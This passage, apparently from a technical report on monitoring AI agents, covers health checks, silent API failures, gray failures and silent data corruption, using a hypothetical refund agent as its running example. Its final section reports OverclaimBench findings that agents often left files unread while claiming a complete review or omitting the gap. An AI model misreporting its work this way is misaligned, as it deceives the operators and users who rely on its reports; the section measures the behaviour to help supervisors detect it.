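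Recovery can also cause failures when many agents retry at once. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 agents encountered a brief provider error at the same time. They all retried at the same fixed interval, so they hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently. The remedy is to lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random amount to it.

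### What an agent depends on

The refund agent has six main dependencies. The checks below are examples of what the shop could run:

| Dependency | Check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Send a short question with a known answer every minute | 1,440 small calls a day | Worse answers on difficult cases |
| Credentials | Make a harmless request with each key and read its expiry date | One call per key | A key that can read orders but not pay refunds |
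| Quota | Read the remaining allowance, where the provider reports it with each reply | Almost nothing | Other agents using up the allowance during the run |
| Tools | Look up a test order with known contents | One call per tool | Faults that affect other orders; anything that only a real payment would reveal |
| Memory | Check the age of the index and search for a note that should be there | Seconds per session | A recent note that is false |
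| Context | Compare its length with the limit and look for the standing instructions | Almost nothing | Text that is present but that the model does not use |

At 50 tokens a call, the model check uses 72,000 tokens a day, which adds 0.2% to the roughly 38 million tokens that the shop's 1,000 runs read. If ten copies of the harness each ran the check, they would add 2%. One shared monitor can test the provider for all the copies, but each copy should test its own credentials, because those can fail on one machine while working on the others.

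Checks can also cause failures. Pandey and Singh found a public bug report about a gateway, a program that passes requests from many applications to several model providers. Its liveness check made a database query that blocked the gateway's event loop, so every other request waited until the query finished. Another gateway fault made the quota signal wrong, because the gateway counted requests in progress but did not reduce the count when a provider's error ended one. Eventually the count reached the limit, and the gateway rejected every new request even though none was running.

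### A health gate for memory

An agent can lose its memory without any visible error. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a memory system for Claude Code that Helwig used for months on one project of 633,000 lines of code. The system stores notes, documents and past sessions in a database and searches them on the agent's behalf. Small programs called hooks store or fetch this material at fixed points, such as when a session starts or a prompt arrives.

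At the start of every session, a "health gate" runs eleven checks and prints one line saying either that all passed or what failed and how to fix it. The checks test, for example, how recently the system indexed new material, whether the memory files are intact, and whether every hook that should have run since the last session did. One check sends text to the local model that turns it into vectors, the lists of numbers used for searching by meaning. This check distinguishes between an unreachable server, a missing model, a model that is still loading and one that has hung, because each needs a different fix. If the model is still loading, the gate waits and tries once more before raising an alarm.

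The gate checks whether the memory is healthy by comparing file ages, counts and test results with fixed limits, rather than by using a language model. The same readings therefore always give the same result.

Each hook also writes a row to a log before it does its work. A hook that crashes leaves a failure row, and one that has stopped running leaves a gap that the gate detects at the next session. From 2 July to 30 August 2026, the log recorded 78,933 hook runs and 85 failures, or about one failure in 930 runs. The first three weeks accounted for 84 of the failures, and the last was on 10 August.

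Helwig counts none of the 85 as silent, but he acknowledges that the log would miss a crash before the row is written or a fault in the log itself. The evidence comes from one project with one operator, who never ran a comparable period without the system. Claude also helped build the system, runs it day to day and derived the reported figures.

The gate caused one of the faults Helwig traced. Its test request left out a setting that real requests included, so the server reloaded the model twice each time a hook ran. Together with a network fault, this made one hook take 11.3 seconds, when its budget was 3. The system's 580 offline tests had caught neither cause. A probe should use the same settings as real work, or it may test a different configuration and disturb the system it is checking.

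The gate doesn't check whether a note is true. If the refund agent recorded yesterday that a customer is entitled to free returns, the note can be recent, intact and searchable but still wrong. Helwig's partial answer is to give the output of running code the highest priority, followed by facts established in the current session, stored notes, and what the model learned in training. The refund agent would therefore take the price from the order database, even if its notes gave a different one.

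The model may also fail to use the right text even when it is in the context. In three consecutive sessions early in Helwig's project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the component's design documents were in the context each time. When the context fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Helwig found that compaction tended to preserve the plan but lose the reasons for it, so he keeps standing rules in files that the agent must reread.

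### Tool calls that succeed with the wrong answer

A tool can pass its readiness check and still return wrong data for a particular request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), mostly for scientific databases, and 11 failed silently on at least one request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

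Nothing in such a response reveals the fault, so their system, SilentGuard, has the harness send extra queries. Suppose the refund agent asks how many of a customer's orders the shop has already refunded. The customer has 12 orders, of which 2 were refunded. The harness also asks for the orders that were not refunded and for all the customer's orders. The counts must satisfy

N(customer and refunded) + N(customer and not refunded) = N(customer).

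A working API returns counts of 2, 10 and 12, and the first two add up to the third. If the agent misnames the "refunded" filter and the API ignores it, all three counts are 12 and the sum no longer holds. The harness repeats the test for each condition in the query, which takes two extra queries each time.

Dip and colleagues call this an exact check because it holds for any API that applies its filters correctly. Another exact check rejects any request with a parameter that is not on the API's published list. A third changes a filter's value and flags the result if the count stays the same. Learned checks are patterns found in earlier correct responses, such as "this field is always positive", but a later correct response can break them. SilentGuard estimates a learned check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct responses on which the check held. It treats the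 rate for exact checks as zero.

If a result passes every check, the harness releases it to the agent. If it fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if that passes. After a second failure, the harness withholds the value if the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% or less, and otherwise shows it with a warning. A learned check would need 98 correct responses to reach that cutoff, and none did in the experiments, so SilentGuard withheld values only when they failed exact checks and gave a warning when they failed learned ones. For counts, it also refuses any final answer that did not come from a query that passed. After two refusals, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

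### Evidence and enforcement

In the main experiment, seven models with downloadable weights answered 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 records, such as how many met two or three conditions. Dip and colleagues made the catalogue's server fail silently in six ways, and each fault persisted when the agent asked again. They also ran the questions without faults. The table gives averages over the seven models:

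| Method | Wrong answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Model judge sees the extra queries and advises | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Model judge does not see them, harness blocks what it flags | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Model judge sees them, harness blocks what it flags | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Harness warns, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
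| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A model judge is a language model that assesses another model's work. Without the extra queries, the judge had no basis for a judgment, so blocking answers on its verdict hardly helped. With them, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with faults, but when it could only advise, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. Allowing the agents to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, that share was no more than 4% for any model.

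Three OpenAI models of the GPT-5.6 generation were also vulnerable. Without protection, 70.2% of their answers were wrong, compared with 0.5% with SilentGuard. A warning alone cut one model's error rate to 11.3%, but the other two stayed above 50%. An operator who changes models often should therefore put the decision in the harness.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. It also cut correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%, partly because some faults break the check's own queries but leave the reported count correct. If faults affected a quarter of tasks, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unprotected agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. For refunds, SilentGuard is clearly better, because a person can handle the unanswered cases.

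The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the count check was built to detect. On six new fault types, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. It can't detect an API that matches only the beginning of a value, because the counts still add up. For example, a search for customer 4711 would also return customer 47110. A variant that tried to repair failed counts did worse on these faults, returning 49 wrong values marked as verified.

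On nine real APIs, with one filter name wrong in the documentation, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. The check against published parameters did just as well alone (21.0%) and needs no extra queries, so operators should add it first. However, that check can't detect a wrong value under a correct filter name. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with that check alone. Full SilentGuard cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

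Sending every call twice and using the second response works better than SilentGuard for faults that clear immediately. On a benchmark with such faults, it completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, which rules it out for an agent that pays refunds.

The refund agent mostly looks up single orders and makes payments, so it would benefit less from exact checks than an agent that searches databases. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in 13 public APIs. They found exact checks for all 43 searches and lists but for only 5 of 16 lookups by identifier, and they counted none for the 5 operations that write data. The refund agent's harness can check that the order number returned is the one requested, but not that the price in the record is right.

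### Turns lost on the way to the model

The connection to the model can also fail silently. Pandey and Singh tested a proxy, a program between the agents and the model providers, that kept a shared copy of conversation histories so that it could switch providers during an outage. Nearly all conversations survived a switch intact when 5 ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once, even though the proxy reported success on every request.

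The cause was a race between two requests. Both read the same history, added their own turn, waited for the model and then wrote their version back, so the later write erased the turn the earlier one had added. The model also sometimes received parts of other people's conversations. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were measuring whether the model's replies stayed consistent with what users had told it. The failure occurred in their own test system with a simulated provider, and their catalogue has just five entries, so it can't be used to estimate how common such faults are.

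A harness could catch many lost turns without judging the replies by comparing the number of tokens it sent with the number the model read, which many providers report. The refund agent described earlier has 3,000 tokens of instructions and adds 500 per turn, so the model should read 6,500 on the eighth turn. A report of 6,000 would mean that a turn was missing. This test would not detect a turn replaced by another of the same length.

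Pandey and Singh took their other example of a silent failure from a bug report. A proxy gave every tool call in a reply the same index number, so the receiving program joined the inputs of separate calls into one malformed string. The error appeared only on the next turn, where it looked like a network problem. The harness can catch this by checking that each call's inputs are well formed before it saves them.

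### Faithful answers to the wrong question

Much of readiness checking applies to agents with little change. An expired key or an exhausted quota stops an agent just as it stops any other program, and the same tests detect it. Checking tool results also requires knowing how the API's filters should behave, but not why the agent wants the data.

That knowledge is not always enough. Dip and colleagues reran 60 queries that had led to wrong answers on real APIs despite SilentGuard, and found that the count check would have caught 8. In 14 of the others, the agent had left out one of the conditions in the question. In the remaining 38, it had written a different query whose counts were consistent, for example by searching for plain words instead of using the proper field.

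The refund agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the policy allows three refunds per calendar year, but the agent counts refunds from the past twelve months. The database answers that query correctly, the counts add up, and every dependency is working. A check would have to compare the query with the policy to catch the error.

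## Comparing the monitor's view with the user's view: gray failure

If the refund agent wrongly refuses a request, every check may pass, but the customer knows that the money hasn't arrived. Operators of large cloud systems have long struggled with faults that users notice but monitors don't detect, and have developed ways to use what users see.

### The four combinations

A monitor and a system's users can reach different conclusions about whether the system is working. Huang and Li (2024), in *Gray Failure*, a talk about failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud, call this differential observability. There are four combinations:

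| | Every user finds the system working | At least one user finds it failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports healthy** | Healthy, or a fault with no effect yet | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports failing** | Backup components hide the fault from users | Detected failure, such as a crash |

A fault can move from one cell to another. Huang and Li describe a storage server that was short of free space and crashed during a write. Rebooting did not free any space, but the storage system's manager then listed the server as healthy and sent it more writes. After it crashed again, the manager removed it as broken and copied its data to other servers.

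Averages are one reason monitors miss problems that users experience. AWS's *Gray failures*, part of an older guide, describes three applications that use the same system and have average delays of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The system's monitor measures the average across all three, which is 53, and raises an alarm if it exceeds 60. If the first application's delay jumps to 70, the average rises to only (70 + 53 + 56) / 3 = 59.7. The alarm stays off, although that application now waits 40% longer.

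The shop could miss a failure in the same way. Suppose 40 of its 1,000 daily refund requests involve gift cards and the payment tool starts to reject all of them. If nothing else fails, the failure rate is 4%. Liang's draft tolerates errors on 5% of requests, so the agent would still count as "healthy" even though no customer with a gift card would get a refund.

### A leader that answered "imok"

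The talk's other example comes from ZooKeeper, the coordination service in which OmegaGen's watchdog detected a stuck lock. A ZooKeeper cluster has a leader and several followers. The leader proposes each change to the data, waits for followers to acknowledge it and then commits it. If the leader's heartbeats stop, the followers elect a new leader.

The original bug report, Apache ZooKeeper's *Network issues can cause cluster to hang due to near-deadlock*, explains how a cluster could freeze without an election:

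1. The leader copies its data over the network to another machine. It locks each item while sending it, so that the item can't change halfway through.
2. The machine at the other end disappears. Under Linux's default settings, the leader's network write hangs for more than 15 minutes before it fails, and the lock stays in place all that time.
3. A client asks to change the locked item. The thread that handles the first stage of every write waits for the lock, and later writes queue up behind it.
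4. Another thread keeps sending heartbeats, so the followers don't elect a new leader.

The cluster could not make progress until someone killed the leader or the connection timed out. The leader kept passing ZooKeeper's own health check, in which a monitor sends the command `ruok` ("are you OK?") and a running server answers `imok`. The developers fixed the bug by having the leader make a private copy of the item and release the lock before writing to the network.

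According to Apache ZooKeeper's documentation, a server's `imok` reply means that its process is active, but not necessarily that it has joined the cluster. In a request that is still open, a user reported that a server can also reply `imok` after an error that prevents it from serving clients. Automatic tools that restart a server only when it fails to reply would leave that server running.

Other programs did detect problems with the frozen leader. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports that a Cassandra database that relied on the cluster had many request timeouts and a growing backlog of its own unserved requests. Followers that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors. These programs tried to handle the errors but had no way to report them to the failure detector.

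### Turning every caller into a reporter

Huang and colleagues built a system called Panorama to collect this evidence. When a call to another component fails, a program typically retries, uses an old result or closes the connection. Panorama's analysis tool reads the program's source code, finds the calls that cross from one process or thread to another, and adds a line that also reports the error. In an agent's harness, the result might look like this:

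```python
try:
    order = order_db.lookup(order_id)
except TimeoutError:
    report(subject="order-db", status="unhealthy", context="lookup")
    order = retry_lookup(order_id)
```

The harness asks the order database for an order. If the database takes too long to answer, the `report` line records which component failed and what the harness was doing, and the harness retries as before. Without that line, a successful retry would hide the fault from everyone else. Panorama also records the time and the reporter's name, and it collects reports of successful calls.

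A small Panorama program runs next to each process, stores the process's reports and exchanges them with other Panorama programs that watch the same component. It judges the component's health by grouping the reports by reporter and context, favouring recent ones, and taking a majority across reporters for each context. Old reports expire. Huang and colleagues considered acting on any recent bad report, but then a single faulty reporter could get a healthy component marked as unhealthy. Trusting only the latest report would make a component with intermittent errors look healthy whenever its last call succeeded.

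The majority rule can hide a gray failure. If a fault affects only one of three callers, as in AWS's example, the other two outvote that caller unless they were using the component for something else. Operators should look at minority reports as well as the verdict. A majority can also be wrong. In one test, many overloaded followers reported a healthy ZooKeeper leader as faulty because of delays they had caused themselves, and Panorama declared the leader unhealthy.

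An early version of Panorama missed a failure because of a queue. At PagerDuty, a company that makes alerting software, one of ZooKeeper's critical threads died while the heartbeats continued. Every request had to pass through that thread, but the thread before it only put requests in a queue with room for about two billion. Each handover succeeded, so Panorama recorded the dead thread as healthy. Huang and colleagues changed Panorama to record a handover as "pending" until the request is complete, and "unhealthy" if it stays pending too long.

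Agents also need to distinguish an accepted request from a completed one. When a payment service returns "accepted", it may only have put the refund in a queue. The harness should record the refund as pending until the money has moved.

### What Panorama detected

Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 gray failures from production: five in ZooKeeper, four each in Cassandra and the file system HDFS, and two in the database HBase. In every case, the service was severely disrupted while the failing component appeared healthy. Panorama detected each failure in less than 7 seconds.

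The systems' built-in detectors, the φ detector and a research system called Falcon, all run for comparison, together caught only one of the failures within 300 seconds. Cassandra's built-in detector caught it after 86 seconds. By then, a dead thread had let the memory fill up and the partial failure had become complete.

Panorama raised few false alarms. In 25 hours of normal running with ZooKeeper, it produced 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 (0.08%) were negative, all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting. Panorama increased request latency by less than 3%. Developers must tell the analysis tool which functions call other components, which took one person about a day and a half for HDFS.

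Panorama relies on errors that a caller's code can recognise, such as a time-out, a broken connection or a reply with a missing signature, so it would miss a refund of the wrong amount.

### Four principles

Huang and Li draw four principles from this research and from their work on Azure. The last column of the table applies them to the refund agent:

| Principle | Practice at Azure | What the shop could do |
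|---|---|---|
| Close the observation gap, because heartbeats are not enough | Let customers report problems, and run test workloads like theirs | Store complaints next to the agent's health data |
| Approximate the application's view | Estimate customers' time-outs from network freezes on the host machines | Count customers who ask twice about the same order |
| Use the power of scale | Compare failures across clusters to find a bad software release | Pool reports from all copies of the agent |
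| Use patterns over time | Look for slow memory leaks over days or weeks | Watch for a gradual rise in tokens per refund |

A cloud provider has to approximate its customers' view because it often can't look inside their machines, either for legal and security reasons or because collecting the data would use too many resources. The shop can't see its customers' bank accounts either, but a second request about the same order suggests that the first went wrong.

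A fault can be minor in each cluster but serious across the fleet, so a watchdog that monitors only one cluster will miss it. Azure therefore has a central system that collects data on failures and software updates from all clusters and identifies which update caused the failures.

Azure uses a system called RESIN to detect memory leaks. A single machine's memory use varies too much with its workload to give a clear signal, so RESIN counts the machines on which a given program uses an amount of memory in a certain range, such as 50 to 100 megabytes. It raises an alert when the count is more than three standard deviations above its usual average. Huang and Li report that RESIN cut reboots due to low memory by a factor of 41.

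Later work has combined more of these views. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* describes PANACEA, which compares signals from host machines, the virtual machines on them and the applications inside. PANACEA runs on millions of hosts.

### Twenty-two silent failures in an agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the best record of such failures in an agent system. Wu operates a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, calls models from eight providers, and sends digests and answers through chat apps. It has 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks from April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green.

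Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A chat app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | The model left out a line, so users saw a separator where the title should be |
| A layer of software drops the error or its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
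| The system turns the error into false content | 4 | A report on an invented platform crisis |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | Nobody added a finished daily job to the schedule, so it never ran |

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and saved its notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the harness reserved that name for instructions. Any text in the file triggered an instruction to send only a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The model then answered every message from the user with the acknowledgement, and the gateway to the chat apps removed it before delivery. The user received nothing, although every component was working as designed.

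The 60-day case involved failing backups to an external disk. The operating system was blocking both the backups and some of the tools Wu used to investigate them.

Wu found that how long a fault went unnoticed depended more on where it was than on how complex the code was. Ordinary bugs showed up in a test or in the next run. The faults that lasted for weeks were in places no test covered, such as the gap between the list of jobs that should run and the schedule that started them.

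### From a malformed character to a platform crisis

One incident began with a job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes every night. The job called a model many times to extract "signals" from the notes, and then once more to combine the signals into a report. It went wrong in five steps:

1. One note contained a malformed character from a web page. The program that prepared the request to the model failed halfway through writing it, which left the request incomplete.
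2. The software in front of the model rejected the request with error code 400.
3. The job printed the error message on the same channel as its results, so the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" went into the store of signals.
4. The final model call received these messages and looked for a theme in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which had never happened.
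5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

A simplified script shows the third step:

```bash
extract() {
  call_model "$1" || echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON"
}
signals=$(extract note.txt)
```

The last line stores everything that `extract` prints in `signals`. If the model call fails, `extract` prints the error message, and the script stores it as if it were a signal. Adding `>&2` to the end of the `echo` line sends the message to standard error instead and leaves `signals` empty. Wu made several fixes, but considers this the one that broke the chain.

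Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is fluent and fits the context but is false. In another case, the system saved an automatic alert in the user's chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model said it had received a follow-up task and told the user to give a system program access to the whole disk.

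A fail-plausible error is harder to detect than an ordinary gray failure because both the user and the monitor can miss it. ZooKeeper's clients knew that their writes had failed, but the reader of a well-written, erroneous report on a crisis has no such sign, so the reader and the monitor both classify the system as healthy. The failure then falls in the top left cell of the table of combinations, and comparing the two views doesn't reveal it until someone checks the report against its sources.

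### Who noticed

A person found about 70% of Wu's silent failures by reading the output as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output without writing any code, and reports that this continued to find more failures than the automatic checks did.

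These figures describe one system with one unusually attentive operator. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The study includes only failures that were silent at first and found later. It leaves out failures that the tests caught early, which partly explains the tests' poor score. It also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, so the longest may go unnoticed for more than 60 days.

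Other evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside Wu's system. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures (17%), in which code could pass its tests but still be insecure. The tasks came from two security-focused collections, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in other work.

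In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that the quality of Claude Code had declined. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, and the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The cause was three changes that affected different groups of users at different times. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on an earlier decline that its evaluations also missed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

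Wu then tried to automate the reader's role. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that searches the output for five warning signs, such as error codes in a digest, and sends suspicious texts to a model judge. The judge must quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that isn't in the text. On test cases, the five rules caught all six known kinds of false output and flagged none of the four sound texts, but they missed all four new kinds of false output.

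Of 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 left nothing in the output for such a program to read, for example because a job never ran. The program flagged nothing in its first 12 days of live use, which could mean that nothing was wrong or that it missed something. It also failed silently ten times during the study. A program like this can take over the search for known errors, but someone still has to read the output to find new ones.

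### Treating disagreement as an alarm

The shop can apply this by collecting reports from three groups and comparing them with what its monitor showed at the time. Customers can report whether they received the right sum. Callers, such as the website that passes requests to the agent, can report whether they got an answer. Downstream systems, such as the payment service and the accounts, record what the agent did. Each report should include the same fields as in Panorama, plus the run number so that staff can find the matching log.

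If a report describes a failure while the monitor shows "healthy", the disagreement is a reason to investigate:

| Report | Monitor at that time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The website got empty replies to 12 requests in a row | Heartbeats on time | Alert staff at once |
| The accounts show no payment for a run that the agent marked as paid | Run completed | Alert staff at once |
| One customer says that a refund was £20 short | Run completed | Check that run |
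| Five customers with gift cards say they got nothing | 96% of requests succeed | Alert staff and hold gift card refunds |

The response to a disagreement depends on how often that source disagrees on a normal day. The refund agent makes 50 mistakes a day. Suppose 30 of them leave customers with too little money and a third of those customers complain. The shop then gets 10 justified complaints on a normal day, so it can't treat each one as an emergency. A cluster of complaints about the same kind of order is more informative. The accounts should always match a completed payment once it has had time to clear, so a single mismatch is enough to act on.

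Microsoft lets its cloud customers report that their systems are slow, unreachable or down, and combines each report with those of other customers. According to its documentation, it then looks for changes, outages and other events that affected the same resource at the same time. The shop could likewise check whether a new prompt, model or policy file went live shortly before a cluster of complaints.

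Panorama assumes that components trust one another, but a customer who complains may be mistaken about the policy or may be lying to get a second refund. Staff should therefore treat a complaint as evidence rather than proof, and check the payment record before they correct a refund or stop the agent.

Reports also miss mistakes that favor the recipient. In the other 20 of the day's 50 errors, the agent pays customers too much or pays people who are owed nothing, and few of them will complain. The payment service and the accounts record these refunds as normal payments, so the agent looks healthy from every view.

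## Why a healthy run can still do the wrong task

The refund agent's overpayments go unnoticed because no check compares a payment with the refund policy. Health checks were never meant to do that. They work well when five things are true:

1. There is a cheap test of "working" that everyone agrees on.
2. The result does not depend on the component's own judgement of its work.
3. A broken component gives a bad signal, such as an error or silence, and not a convincing wrong answer.
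4. A component that passes the probe will probably succeed on real requests.
5. The component does not change its behaviour in response to the test.

The web shop in the Kubernetes example nearly meets all five assumptions. A request to `/alive` uses almost no resources, and a fixed range of status codes counts as success. The program returns a status code without assessing its own work. If it hangs, it doesn't reply. The same server handles probes and customers' requests, and it doesn't learn from either. But ordinary services can also break these assumptions, sometimes because of the processor itself.

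### Processors that return wrong answers

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook. A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size and skipped any file of size zero. One machine sometimes computed a size of zero for files that were not empty, so the program skipped them. Engineers traced the fault to core 59, one of the processor's computing units, which computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly computed 142 for 1.1⁵², so a probe using that calculation would have passed. Neither the machine's logs nor its health monitoring showed a problem.

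A program can end normally and report no error even though its output is wrong, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) points out that most system software implicitly assumes processors are fail-stop, meaning that they either work correctly or stop. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective, while the industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently.

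Short tests rarely expose such a chip. In Google's tests, the median processor with this defect gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days of checking. At that rate, a ten-minute run of the same tests would catch the defect about once in 7,300 tries. Mitra and colleagues also describe tests that seemed comprehensive because they found fewer and fewer defects, until further testing found many more.

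Checking for obviously invalid results does not help much either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. Only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", values that a program can easily recognise as invalid.

On one type of server at Google, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, later tests found 29%, and checks inside important services found 10%. Indirect evidence, such as repeated crashes on the same core, revealed the other 49%. When engineers investigated cores suspected because of repeated crashes, they found that over 70% corrupted data. A chip that fails silently often also fails visibly, so a conventional monitor has some chance of finding it.

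Ordinary services therefore also return convincing wrong answers, but far less often than agents do. As a rough estimate, if one chip in a thousand is defective and each defective chip gives a wrong output every 51 days, the average across all chips is one wrong output per chip about every 140 years. The refund agent makes 50 mistakes a day. An operator can reasonably trust a processor until there is evidence against it, but an agent with that error rate needs checking even when nothing looks wrong.

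### What testing before release covers

Before releasing a program, developers normally check that it is correct by reviewing the code and running it on inputs with known answers. A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, so a refund calculation that passes a test on Monday will pass it again on Tuesday. The health check then only has to confirm that the tested program is still running.

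The shop can test its agent's harness in this way, but the model chooses its steps anew in each run. Steinder and Franke write that conventional services interact along paths engineers have validated, while agents design their interactions as they go. Testing an agent before release measures how often it succeeds but cannot guarantee that the next run will succeed.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each task in two parts of τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at the retail tasks. It succeeded at least once on 92% of the tasks, but all four times on only 58%. Its results were mixed on the other 34%, so one passed test would have been a poor guide to the next attempt.

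Repeated tests are more useful. If every retail task had been equally hard for GPT-5, it would have succeeded four times in a row on only 0.79⁴ = 39% of them. It actually did so on 58%, so it was more reliable on some tasks than on others. The shop could use repeated tests to find the kinds of refund it should not leave to the agent. The short question it sends the model every minute cannot identify these, because answering it involves no policy, tools or customer.

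### Failures that look like results

Most failed runs would not trigger the checks for a dead or stuck agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs from the original error to its visible effect. In 72, the agent delivered a wrong output. Only 23 ended with no answer, for example because the agent stalled or used up its budget. Heartbeats, progress counters and spending limits could have flagged at most those 23 runs, about a quarter of the total.

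The errors also took a median of 5 recorded steps to produce a symptom. In one of the collections studied, a made-up fact typically led to a visible failure after 5 steps, and a misread observation did so after 8.5. By then the agent may have acted on the error several times, and its final output can look sound, as with the fail-plausible errors Wu recorded.

### What agents report about their own work

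A supervisor could still catch these failures if agents reported them. Ordinary health checks also rely on self-reports, such as ZooKeeper's `imok`, but a programmer decided in advance when ZooKeeper would send that reply. An agent's final message comes from the same model that did the work, and the model writes a new one each time.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such messages match the work. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent must review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service for security or to check mathematical proofs. The agents could have finished every review, since the files fit in each model's context and the tools worked. The instructions did not push the agents to hide anything.

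To measure reading, Smyth and colleagues looked for lines of text that occur in only one of a scenario's files. If at least one such line appeared in the output of the agent's tools, they counted the file as "touched". Seeing the file's name was not enough. Reading by subagents, to which the main agent had delegated work, did count. A simple version of the test in Python would be:

```python
def touched(name, corpus, tool_output):
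    others = set()
    for other, lines in corpus.items():
        if other != name:
            others.update(lines)
    unique = set(corpus[name]) - others
    return bool(unique & tool_output)
```

Here `corpus` holds the lines of every file, and `tool_output` is the set of lines that the tools returned during the run. The function removes from the chosen file every line that also occurs elsewhere, then checks whether any remaining line reached the agent. This measure is generous, because one line is enough for a file to count as touched. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

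A model judge then compared the list of untouched files with the agent's closing message and any report it had saved. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents failed to report. The twelve models produced 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
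| Left a file unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left a file unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left a file unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

At least one file went unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs were misleading about it, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file. Runs that disclosed the gap missed defects even more often, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

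In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to use subagents led it to read more files, but did not make it more honest about the reviews it still left incomplete. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of those reviews did not disclose the gap.

The 67.9% is not an estimate for agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The finding about honesty is more useful to a supervisor. Every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete runs, so an agent's closing message is weak evidence that it has finished a review.

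A harness can check what an agent has read in the same way, because it already has the output of the agent's tools. Before the refund agent pays, for example, the harness could check that a line from the relevant section of the policy had reached the model. This would catch an agent that never looked at the rule, but not one that misread it.

### Reports from real projects

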